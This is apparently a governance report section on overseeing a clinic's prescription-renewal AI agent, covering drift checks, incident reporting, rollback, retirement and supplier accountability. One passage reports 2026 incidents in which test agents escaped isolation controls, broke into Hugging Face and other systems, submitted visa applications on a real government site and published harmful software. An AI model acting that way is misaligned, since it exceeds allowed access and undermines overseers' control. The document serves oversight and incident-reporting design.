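To tell the two kinds of drift apart, the clinic could keep 500 old replies that clinicians have graded. Suppose the judge used to approve 98 percent of live replies and now approves 95 percent. The clinic has the judge grade the 500 old replies again. If its approval rate on them has also fallen, the judge has changed, because the replies are the same. If it gives the same grades, the agent or the patients have probably changed. The old replies can't show whether the judge grades replies to new kinds of message correctly,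 so clinicians must also grade recent replies.

A judge becomes less useful as a monitor once the clinic uses its scores to improve the agent. If staff try 20 versions of the instructions and keep the one with the highest score, they may pick the version whose mistakes the judge is worst at noticing. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians compare the new version with the old one on cases that nobody used in development, without knowing which version wrote which reply. They acknowledge that several of the findings they cite come from recent preprints and need confirmation. But they also cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges. In 13 of those studies, no human expert checked the judge.

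For some errors, clinicians cannot give a reliable correct answer. In an audit of 124 urology consultations, three specialists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts and often disagreed about which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered. The clinic can ask two clinicians to grade some requests independently and record how often they differ. If they disagree on 4 percent of renewals, a change of 1 percentage point in the agent's apparent error rate may be due to which clinicians were on duty that week.

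When answers are missing, an agent's written reasoning could still show that the agent noticed a symptom and ignored it. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The clinic should therefore use written reasoning to find leads, and still phone a sample of patients to find out what happened to them.

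## Reporting incidents, withdrawing versions and retiring systems

Suppose the pharmacist who phones patients learns that the agent renewed a patient's amlodipine after she had written about swollen ankles. Clinicians search the log, find eleven similar renewals since the last model update, and switch back to the earlier version. That protects the clinic's own patients, but other clinics may use the same model and will repeat the mistake unless someone tells them. Aviation has the most developed system for passing news of a fault from the person who notices it to everyone who has the same product.

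### From a near miss to a fleet-wide fix

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could descend once air traffic control cleared them to approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

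In 1976, the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send it confidential accounts of mistakes and hazards. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. Analysts remove identifying details before they add a report to a public database, and they alert the FAA or a manufacturer to urgent hazards.

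People also have a personal reason to report. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspension, even if it learns of the violation from someone else. Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations don't qualify. ASRS now receives about 100,000 reports a year. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes a new FAA order that extends such protection to certain safety information shared by industry groups. The clinic could offer its staff similar terms. A nurse who pasted an untested line into the agent's instructions is more likely to admit it if she knows she won't be punished.

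When people are hurt, aviation relies on mandatory reports and independent investigators. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down, injuring several people, and the pilots diverted to Tampa. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened an investigation. The board is separate from the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It can demand evidence, and US law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages.

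Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight control computer running a recent software version. On 28 November, EASA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a legally binding order that identifies the affected aircraft, the work their operators must do and the deadline. After the deadline, operators may not carry passengers in an affected aircraft until they have completed the work. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. On most of them, mechanics reinstalled the previous software version, which took a few hours, while others needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work.

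EASA acted within a month, before the investigators had finished. It could act that quickly because a remedy was known and airlines record the equipment and completed directives for every aircraft. An AI supplier knows which customers use a version of its model but may not know which of them have built agents that issue prescriptions.

Medical device recalls depend more on the manufacturer. It must generally report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA within 30 days, and it usually starts a recall itself, although the FDA can order one. The FDA puts recalls into three classes, and Class I covers products with a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death. In many recalls, the manufacturer corrects the device where it is, with new software or instructions. The manufacturer checks that customers received the notice and acted on it, contacting all of them or a sample, depending on the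 danger. A recall notice does not by itself forbid a hospital to keep using the device, whereas an airworthiness directive would forbid an airline to keep flying the affected aircraft.

### Releasing in stages and going back

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users first and to more only if it causes no trouble. Rollback means returning a deployed system to an earlier version. If the developer finds a fault at the first stage, there are few users to move back.

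If the clinic gave a new version 5 percent of its requests, or 100 a day, clinicians could check each day's decisions in five hours. A version that wrongly renewed 1 prescription in 100 would make about one such error on the first day, compared with 20 in a full release. A week without an error would show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 230, so staging catches common faults but often misses rare ones. The clinic also has to decide beforehand what will trigger a rollback and who may order it. For example, it could let any clinician on duty restore the previous version after one wrong renewal of a blood thinner.

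On 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Customers could choose to stay a version or two behind on the company's main security program, but CrowdStrike updated the program's attack-detection data files for everyone at once. The new file made the program look for 21 values when the program supplied only 20. A fault in the checking software let the file through, and earlier tests had never used the 21st value.

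CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, many computers were crashing every time they restarted and could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them one by one. The company now releases these files in stages as well and gives customers more control over when they receive them. The clinic's equivalents are the agent's instructions, notes and reference data. Changes to these can do as much damage as a new model, so they need their own staged releases. The switch that restores the old version also has to work after the agent has failed.

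UN Regulation 156, which has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024, requires carmakers to have an approved system for managing software updates. The certificate for this system lasts at most three years. Before each update, the manufacturer identifies the vehicles that should receive it, confirms that the update is compatible with their current configuration, and records whether it affects any function that authorities have approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need to extend the approval first. An identification number links the approved software to the vehicle. After a wireless update, the driver must be told whether it succeeded. If it failed, the vehicle must return to the previous version or go into a safe state.

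The United States does not apply this regulation, but its recall system covers software. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 robotaxis because they could drive past stopped school buses with their lights flashing. It had already updated the whole fleet's software remotely in November. The school district in Austin still reported further violations after the update, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. Waymo could use its records to confirm that every car had the new software, but finding out whether it worked required observing the cars around school buses.

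### What the rules for AI require

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. The provider must report once it finds that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A clinic that rolled back its agent should therefore keep a copy of the faulty configuration. Where medical device law already requires reports of injuries, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, this one does not apply yet.

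Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Members of the public can also send confidential reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records act, according to a copy of the law on CounselStack, so other developers cannot learn from them by requesting copies.

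*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the three state laws define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Rules like these would have required TWA to report its crash but not United to report its near miss.

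Newer schemes come closer to covering agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing the process. The next day, federal agencies published voluntary practices for responding to incidents. In September, OpenAI had introduced a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and disclosed six more incidents, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026). *Got a rogue AI?* (Euronews, 2026) describes a hotline that encourages agents to report one another.

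These schemes mostly concern the largest developers. None of the schemes for frontier developers would require the clinic to tell another about the swollen ankles. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent reporting that also covers agents and openly available models, and note that hundreds of thousands of agent tools were already in circulation by early 2026.

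### The agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had accessed external computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for answers to their test. Anthropic's models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a connection open. The models accessed three organisations' systems and mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

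The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026):

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest sign or incident | Late May, when a team saw an agent use the internet without permission | April |
| Discovery | 19 July, after a security alert | 23 to 24 July, in a review of 141,006 past test runs |
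| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July |
| First response | Stopped the test runs and began a wider investigation | Stopped all cybersecurity tests |
| Later changes | Isolated the main model involved, delayed training, set new rules for escalating alarms | More monitoring of tests and stricter checks on testing partners |

Both companies disclosed the incidents within about a week of discovering them, but discovery took much longer. At OpenAI, the May observation did not reach the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July, much as United's warning had not reached the other airline. The leaders repaired the affected system and restarted the tests, and within days the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

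OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the flagged activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so that estimate benefits from hindsight.

Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had published its account, and within three days of that publication it had identified all three of its own incidents. Neither of the two affected organisations it reached had noticed anything. This is strong evidence for sharing reports between companies, since one company's disclosure led another to find failures that had gone undetected for up to three months.

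The reporting laws contributed little. A California official told legislators that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The state's emergency office added that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen the law, as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act would have the same gap, because it would require reports only of events outside "structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

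OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that the company limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. They therefore could not investigate why the warning in May had gone no further, whereas an NTSB investigator could pursue such a question without an airline's permission.

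The European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January, with possible fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

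Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report events that reveal unexpected behaviour, dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody was harmed. To keep the work manageable, most reports could be periodic, and companies could combine and anonymise them. A wider duty would bring in many minor reports, so someone would have to sort them, as NASA's analysts do. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists this sorting among the choices California still has to make.

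### What a rollback cannot undo

Suppose the clinic releases a new model to everyone on a Monday and discovers on Thursday morning that it treats mild swelling as harmless. Switching back prevents more of these errors, but the new version has already handled 6,000 requests. The clinic can rerun those requests through the old version, with its tools switched off, and look for prescriptions that the new version renewed and the old one would have referred. If there are 60, clinicians can review them in three hours. They then have to phone patients who have already collected their tablets.

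Every renewal by the agent also adds a date of last supply to the patient's record. If a clinician cancels a prescription but leaves that date in place, the run-time monitor will block the patient's next repeat for 21 days. The agent's messages need correcting too, because a patient who has read that swollen ankles are nothing to worry about may not mention them again, even to a doctor.

The restored version can repeat the fault if it reads notes the withdrawn version left in memory. If the new model wrote on Tuesday that mild swelling needs no referral, the old model will read that note on Thursday and may follow it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes a loop in which an agent's actions create data that it later uses, so a failure in one part can spread to the others. The clinic should label every note with the version that wrote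 it, and set aside everything written since Monday until someone has checked it. Deleting those notes would also lose the new addresses of patients' pharmacies.

Agents have already left such traces outside their developers' control. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over two months of testing. None were processed, but going back to an earlier model would not have withdrawn them. In one of the summer's incidents, an Anthropic model published harmful software, which 15 outside computers ran in the roughly one hour before it was taken down.

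### Retiring an agent

The clinic's supplier will eventually withdraw the model version on which the agent was approved. If the supplier gives 60 days' notice and releases a new version every six weeks, the clinic has time to test one replacement, perhaps two. After the withdrawal, the clinic can no longer roll back to the old version or rerun it to investigate an old complaint, so it has to keep the messages, replies and tool calls, and a record of the configuration that produced them.

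Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, warn that an agent's tool permissions can persist after their original use has ended. Suppose the clinic replaces its agent but forgets to cancel the old one's password for the prescription system. A scheduled task starts the old agent, which finds that a patient's repeat prescription is due and issues it minutes before the new agent does the same. An attacker could also use the password, and nobody would be watching the account.

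Prakash and colleagues propose a register that gives every agent an accountable owner, and a shutdown procedure that cancels an agent's credentials and records that it has done so. In their simulation of three invented healthcare organisations, the full framework reduced incidents by 56 to 63 percent compared with no governance. This result depends on how realistic their assumed probabilities are. When the simulated organisations stopped adopting the framework partway through, about 80 percent of the benefit disappeared.

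People may also depend on the old behaviour. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. So many users objected that the company restored the model for paying subscribers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. At the clinic, a pharmacy may order its stock according to when the agent usually sends prescriptions, and patients may keep writing to the address they have always used. Before switching the agent off, the clinic should ask the people who deal with it what they rely on. It should also have someone read the old inbox for at least two months, since a patient with a 56-day supply may not write again until then.

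## Who does the checking, and who answers for a supplier's model

So far, the clinic has tested its own agent, written its own safety case and decided for itself when to go back to an earlier version. In regulated industries, the people who do this work rarely give it final approval. The people who judge their evidence may work for a regulator, a government-accredited private body, or the manufacturer itself, under authority delegated by the regulator.

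### Who employs the checker

The FDA's own staff review medical devices. They read the manufacturer's evidence and can ask for more, but they generally don't repeat its tests. They normally cannot own shares in companies that earn a substantial part of their income from products the agency regulates. A manufacturer pays most fees regardless of the outcome and cannot choose its reviewer.

In Europe, the maker of any medical device above the lowest risk class usually hires a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. A notified body must not design, make or sell the devices it assesses, or advise their manufacturers. Its assessors' pay must not depend on their findings, and a lead auditor should generally not audit the same company for more than three years in a row. But the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, so these bodies compete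 for business from the companies they assess.

An announced audit can reveal little. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before auditors from its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, arrived. Some 300,000 women had the company's implants when French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. EU law now requires an audit at least once a year and an unannounced one at least every five years. An auditor who visited the clinic once a year would still see only one of the eight or nine model versions its agent used that year.

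The FAA delegates much of its checking to manufacturers through Organization Designation Authorization. A company sets up a unit of its own employees to examine designs and make certain findings on the FAA's behalf. They know the product better than an outsider could, and the FAA could not afford to employ enough specialists to replace them. Before the 737 MAX crashes, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees in this role. The rules already required companies to protect these employees from interference. Yet in a 2016 Boeing survey that a US House committee later obtained, 39 percent of those who answered said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

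Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. For makers of large aircraft, it made several changes:

- The FAA must approve each person who joins the company's unit.
- The FAA must give unit members advisers on its own staff.
- A company supervisor who interferes with a unit member's work can face a fine.
- The manufacturer must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and about design changes that alter what it has reported.
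- The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

The last two address Boeing's extension of MCAS without updating its assumptions or fully informing the FAA. The act also set up an expert panel, which reported in 2024 that Boeing had made its unit more independent. It still found opportunities for retaliation, particularly through decisions about pay and the order of layoffs.

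| | FDA review | European notified body | FAA delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the checker | The government | An accredited organisation | The manufacturer |
| Who chooses the checker | The FDA | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, with the FAA's approval |
| Main protection | Limits on owning shares | No design, sales or advice, and pay that ignores the result | Fines for interference, and the FAA's power to withdraw the authorisation |
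| Main weakness | Reviewers depend on what the manufacturer submits | The checker wants to keep its customer | The checker depends on the manufacturer for pay and promotion |

AI suppliers also rely on their own staff to check new models, but those staff usually have no authority from a regulator. When some of OpenAI's testers felt that the sycophantic update was slightly off, no rule required the company to tell a regulator. The clinic could borrow from the 2020 law at little cost by letting the clinician who signs off each release block it, forbidding managers to overrule her, and having someone outside the project hear any complaint about pressure.

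### The attempt to approve companies

A regulator that cannot examine every version of a product might examine the company that makes it. The FDA tried this between 2017 and 2022 in its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, with nine companies including Apple, Roche and Verily. pharmaphorum's *FDA drops PreCert report, new digital health guidances* describes the aim as certifying companies and their internal processes instead of individual devices and apps.

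FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes a model in which a company would first demonstrate "organizational excellence". The FDA would then decide whether a particular product needed review before sale, and shorten any review it required. Data from real use would show whether the product remained safe and effective. This would have been far more practical than a submission for each version of an agent whose model changes every six weeks.

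The pilot ended without a scheme because the FDA's powers concern products. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* quotes an expert who had warned early on that the agency lacked the legal authority to carry out the plan in full. The FDA conceded the point in its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). According to Nelson Mullins' *FDA Concludes Software Pre-Cert Pilot Program, Noting Federal Legislative Action is Needed*, the agency concluded that fast-changing software could benefit from a new framework, but that this would take an act of Congress.

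The pilot therefore did not show whether a well-run company can be trusted to release safe updates by itself. Boeing is a reason for caution, because it had decades of experience and hundreds of authorised checkers when it extended MCAS, and would probably have passed a test of organisational excellence.

The FDA is now running a different experiment, a pilot called TEMPO. According to MedTech Dive, it exempts selected products from authorisation before sale while companies collect data from real use. It doesn't certify companies. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

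### Software that someone else wrote

Pre-Cert would also have examined only the company that makes the device, and that company may know little about the model inside it. Medical and aviation standards have long addressed a milder form of this problem, because manufacturers often buy operating systems and other software.

IEC 62304, the medical software standard, uses the term "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) for a component that its developer did not make for medical devices, or that lacks adequate records of its development. A general-purpose language model fits this definition. A manufacturer may use SOUP but must record its name, supplier and exact version. For software that could injure someone, the manufacturer must also state what it needs the component to do, consider how a failure could cause harm, and check the supplier's published list of faults. The manufacturer also needs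 a plan for upgrades and for the end of the supplier's support.

These steps are harder with a language model than with an operating system. The clinic can write a requirement that the model recognise swollen ankles as a possible side effect of amlodipine, but the supplier has never promised that it will. The supplier may publish scores on medical questions but no list of the messages its model misreads, whereas an operating system's fault list describes bugs that engineers can reproduce.

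Aviation rules require more evidence. Under DO-178C, a company that reuses "previously developed software" must work out what a failure could do in the new aircraft. If the existing evidence falls short of the level required for that risk, the company must supply what is missing, sometimes by reconstructing design documents from the code. Some makers of airborne operating systems therefore sell the evidence with the software. Since 2004, the FAA has also allowed suppliers of reusable components to submit their evidence once, with each aircraft developer adding the parts that depend on the aircraft.

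No one could assemble such a package for today's general-purpose models, because engineers cannot reconstruct a design from a network's weights as they can from code.

### A confidential file on the model

In its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA considers letting suppliers of foundation models (general-purpose models on which other companies build products) voluntarily send it a "device master file". The file would give FDA reviewers at least some information about the model, and the agency already uses such files for device components. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares the idea to how makers of drug capsules can give the FDA a secret recipe without revealing it to the drug companies that buy the capsules.

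According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures and its results on health tests, including results for different patient groups. The file could also include the supplier's commitments on updates. A company that builds a device on the model could refer to the file in its own submission, with the supplier's permission, so the FDA would not have to ask every company for the same facts.

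The file would not amount to approval of the model, so the builder would still have to show that its own device, as configured, was safe for its users and purpose. It might have to do this without reading the file, because the contents would be confidential. Innolitics reports that the FDA doubts suppliers would volunteer, and asks what would make the files useful given the "limited incentive to disclose". A supplier that earns little from medicine has even less reason to show its training data to a regulator.

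The EU's AI Act makes part of this compulsory. Suppliers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on them documentation of the model's capabilities and limits, and keep it up to date. The builder can read this documentation, unlike a confidential file, but the supplier does not have to test the model on anything as specific as repeat prescriptions.

A file also describes the model at only one moment. The FDA asks how device makers should detect a supplier's changes, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency's options for handling those changes range from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to authorisation before the new model goes into use. Lenz points out a gap in the current US quality rules, which call for renewed testing after release when a manufacturer changes the design, even though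 a device can get worse without a design change.

### Suspending an agent when its model changes

Banks face the same problem when a supplier replaces a model they have validated. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose that a bank suspend an agent as soon as its model version changes and let it resume only after it has passed its tests again. The bank would keep a register of its agents that also controls whether they may run. Software would regularly check which version the supplier's service was using, and a change would switch the agent's status to "pending revalidation".

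The bank would then discard its record of how the agent normally reasons, which monitoring software uses as a baseline. Comparing a new model with an old model's baseline could produce false alarms or false reassurance. To build a new baseline, an agent in the highest of three risk tiers would have to complete at least 500 sample runs, and staff would judge the reasoning in at least a tenth of them. The agent would also be tested with hostile instructions and extreme values in its tool calls. The bank could not waive any of this for the top two tiers.

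Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their register in a simulation of 17 agents, some of which used others' output. When one agent failed its tests, the software blocked the six that depended on it, directly or through another agent, and left the other ten running. The simulation used artificial data and included no language model or model update. If all 17 agents had run on the same supplier's model, one update would have suspended them all.

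The clinic could check 50 samples of reasoning in two and a half hours. But even if people checked all 500 runs and found no errors, they could conclude only that the error rate was below about 1 in 170, or 12 requests a day. The clinic would therefore still need its own test messages. A three-day suspension would send 6,000 requests to clinicians, who would need 300 hours to handle them.

The rule makes more sense if the clinic controls when the version changes. The clinic could then test the new version while the old one kept running, and suspend the agent only if the supplier switched models without warning.

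### What suppliers promise about versions

Version pinning means that a customer specifies an exact model version and the supplier keeps running it. Suppliers' published terms as of late 2025 differed considerably:

| Service | How a customer can keep a version | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dated version names | At least 60 days' notice |
| OpenAI | Dated versions, next to names that move to the latest model | Dates set case by case, such as three months' notice for GPT-4.5 Preview |
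| Microsoft Azure | A setting that blocks automatic upgrades until the version retires | At least 12 months of availability for fully released models, and 60 days' notice |
| Amazon Bedrock | Version-specific names | At least 12 months of availability, and six months' notice |

Keeping each version available for a year would greatly ease the clinic's shortage of evidence. The clinic could finish its 150-day count of 300,000 requests and still use the version for about seven months. It would also need to prepare only one or two changes a year instead of eight or nine. But it would keep the old version's known faults for longer and miss some improvements.

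A model's behaviour can change even when its version name stays the same. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's models made some replies worse, although the models themselves had not changed. In the worst hour, one of the faults affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A contract should therefore also require the supplier to report software and hardware changes that could affect the model's answers.

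If the clinic used a model whose weights anyone can download, no supplier could replace it or switch it off. But the clinic would have to run the model on its own servers or pay a company to run it, and there might be nobody to warn the clinic when another user found a dangerous fault.

### Dividing the work for the prescription agent

Suppose the clinic stops building its own agent and buys one from a specialist company, which builds it on the supplier's model. The three could divide the work as follows:

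| | Model supplier | Agent builder | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an update | Announces it, describes known changes and keeps the old version running | Compares the two versions and reruns the safety tests | Decides whether to accept the new version for its patients |
| Limits on the agent | Documents what the model does badly | Builds the monitor that checks doses and intervals | Sets the clinical rules and keeps a clinician on duty |
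| In service | Passes on faults that other customers report | Looks for patterns across all its clinics | Checks live requests, phones patients and reports errors |
| After an injury | Preserves the version for investigators | Investigates, corrects the agent and reports to the regulator | Treats the patient and preserves the records |
| Answers for | Running the version it promised and describing it accurately | The safety of the whole agent, including the model | Using the agent as the builder intended |

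The builder has the widest responsibility because it chose the model and designed the rest of the agent around it. This matches the FDA's position that the device maker must evaluate the finished device. Suppose the agent renews amlodipine for a patient with swollen ankles. If the supplier had replaced the model without changing the version name, it should answer to the builder for breaking its promise. If the supplier had announced the update and the builder released it without testing how the agent handles messages about side effects, the builder would be at fault. If the agent had instead correctly referred the patient's message to the clinic, but nobody there read it for two days, the clinic would be responsible. A clinic that rewrites the agent's instructions takes over part of the builder's role, including testing.

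US healthcare providers want manufacturers to take most of this responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that these companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. ATA Action, a telehealth trade group, has also called for manufacturer accountability (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). MedTech Dive reports that hospitals told the FDA many of them lack the resources to evaluate or monitor AI.

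They have a strong case on testing, because a hundred clinics would waste effort by repeating the same comparison of two models. But a builder can't see that one clinic's patients have stopped mentioning their symptoms, or that its doctors now take six hours to answer a referral. Kellie Owens, an ethicist at New York University, divides the work similarly. She told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working, which in her experience is "not always happening", and that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

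### The Commission's powers over model suppliers

A builder with a few hundred customers has little power over a model supplier with millions. In the EU, a company that builds on a general-purpose model can complain to the European Commission if, for example, the supplier withholds documentation it is required to provide. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026.

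The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do it, using the supplier's interface or the model's source code. It can ask a supplier to comply with the act or reduce a risk, and can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppliers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

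The Commission does not approve models before release, and it focuses most of its closest scrutiny on risks large enough to affect society as a whole. It would be unlikely to open an investigation if one clinic's agent started to overlook swollen ankles. But if it ordered the model behind the clinic's agent off the market, the agent would stop working however well it handled prescriptions, so the clinic's plan for losing its supplier also has to cover a withdrawal ordered by the Commission.

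### Without licences or a shared interest in safety

Critics can object that rules like these work in aviation because legal and commercial pressures reinforce them. The FAA can take away a manufacturer's authorisation, an airline's certificate or a pilot's licence. Victims' families can sue. A crash also frightens passengers away from other airlines, so competitors have a reason to share what they know about hazards. Most companies that sell AI agents need no licence, and their contracts often limit damages to roughly what the customer paid. Their competitors may gain customers when an agent makes a mistake, which gives them less reason to share what they know.

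The objection is strongest for agents in fields such as purchasing or customer service. Healthcare already has some of the same pressures as aviation, since clinicians can lose their licences and patients can sue. But these pressures fall mainly on the clinic, which has the least control over the model.

Under a 2024 European directive on product liability, software counts as a product, and an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving negligence. The rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and cover defects that a manufacturer introduces through an update. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include a model supplier. Courts will still have to decide when a general-purpose model is defective. A supplier could argue that its model was never meant to decide on prescriptions, and that the builder should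 have caught the error.

Requiring approval for every agent would not make up for missing licences and liability, and would cause long delays. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) submission within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers. That is too slow for a model that changes every six weeks. Applying the same process to an agent that answers questions about opening hours would delay a useful service and prevent almost no harm.

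Strict rules can also change what companies build. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include model suppliers and device makers, warns that sharp boundaries between risk categories would encourage manufacturers to design around them instead of around the risks. The Chamber has an interest in lighter rules, but Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, has noticed the same behaviour. She told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in the field are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative tasks.

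A regulator could make this harder by classifying agents by what their tools and permissions allow, as well as by their builders' stated purpose. An agent that can only read the clinic's opening hours would need little more than its builder's own tests. One that can send a prescription to a pharmacy would need an independent check, even if its builder sold it as an administrative assistant. The regulator would also have to examine what an agent tells patients, since bad advice can harm them even if the agent has no tools.
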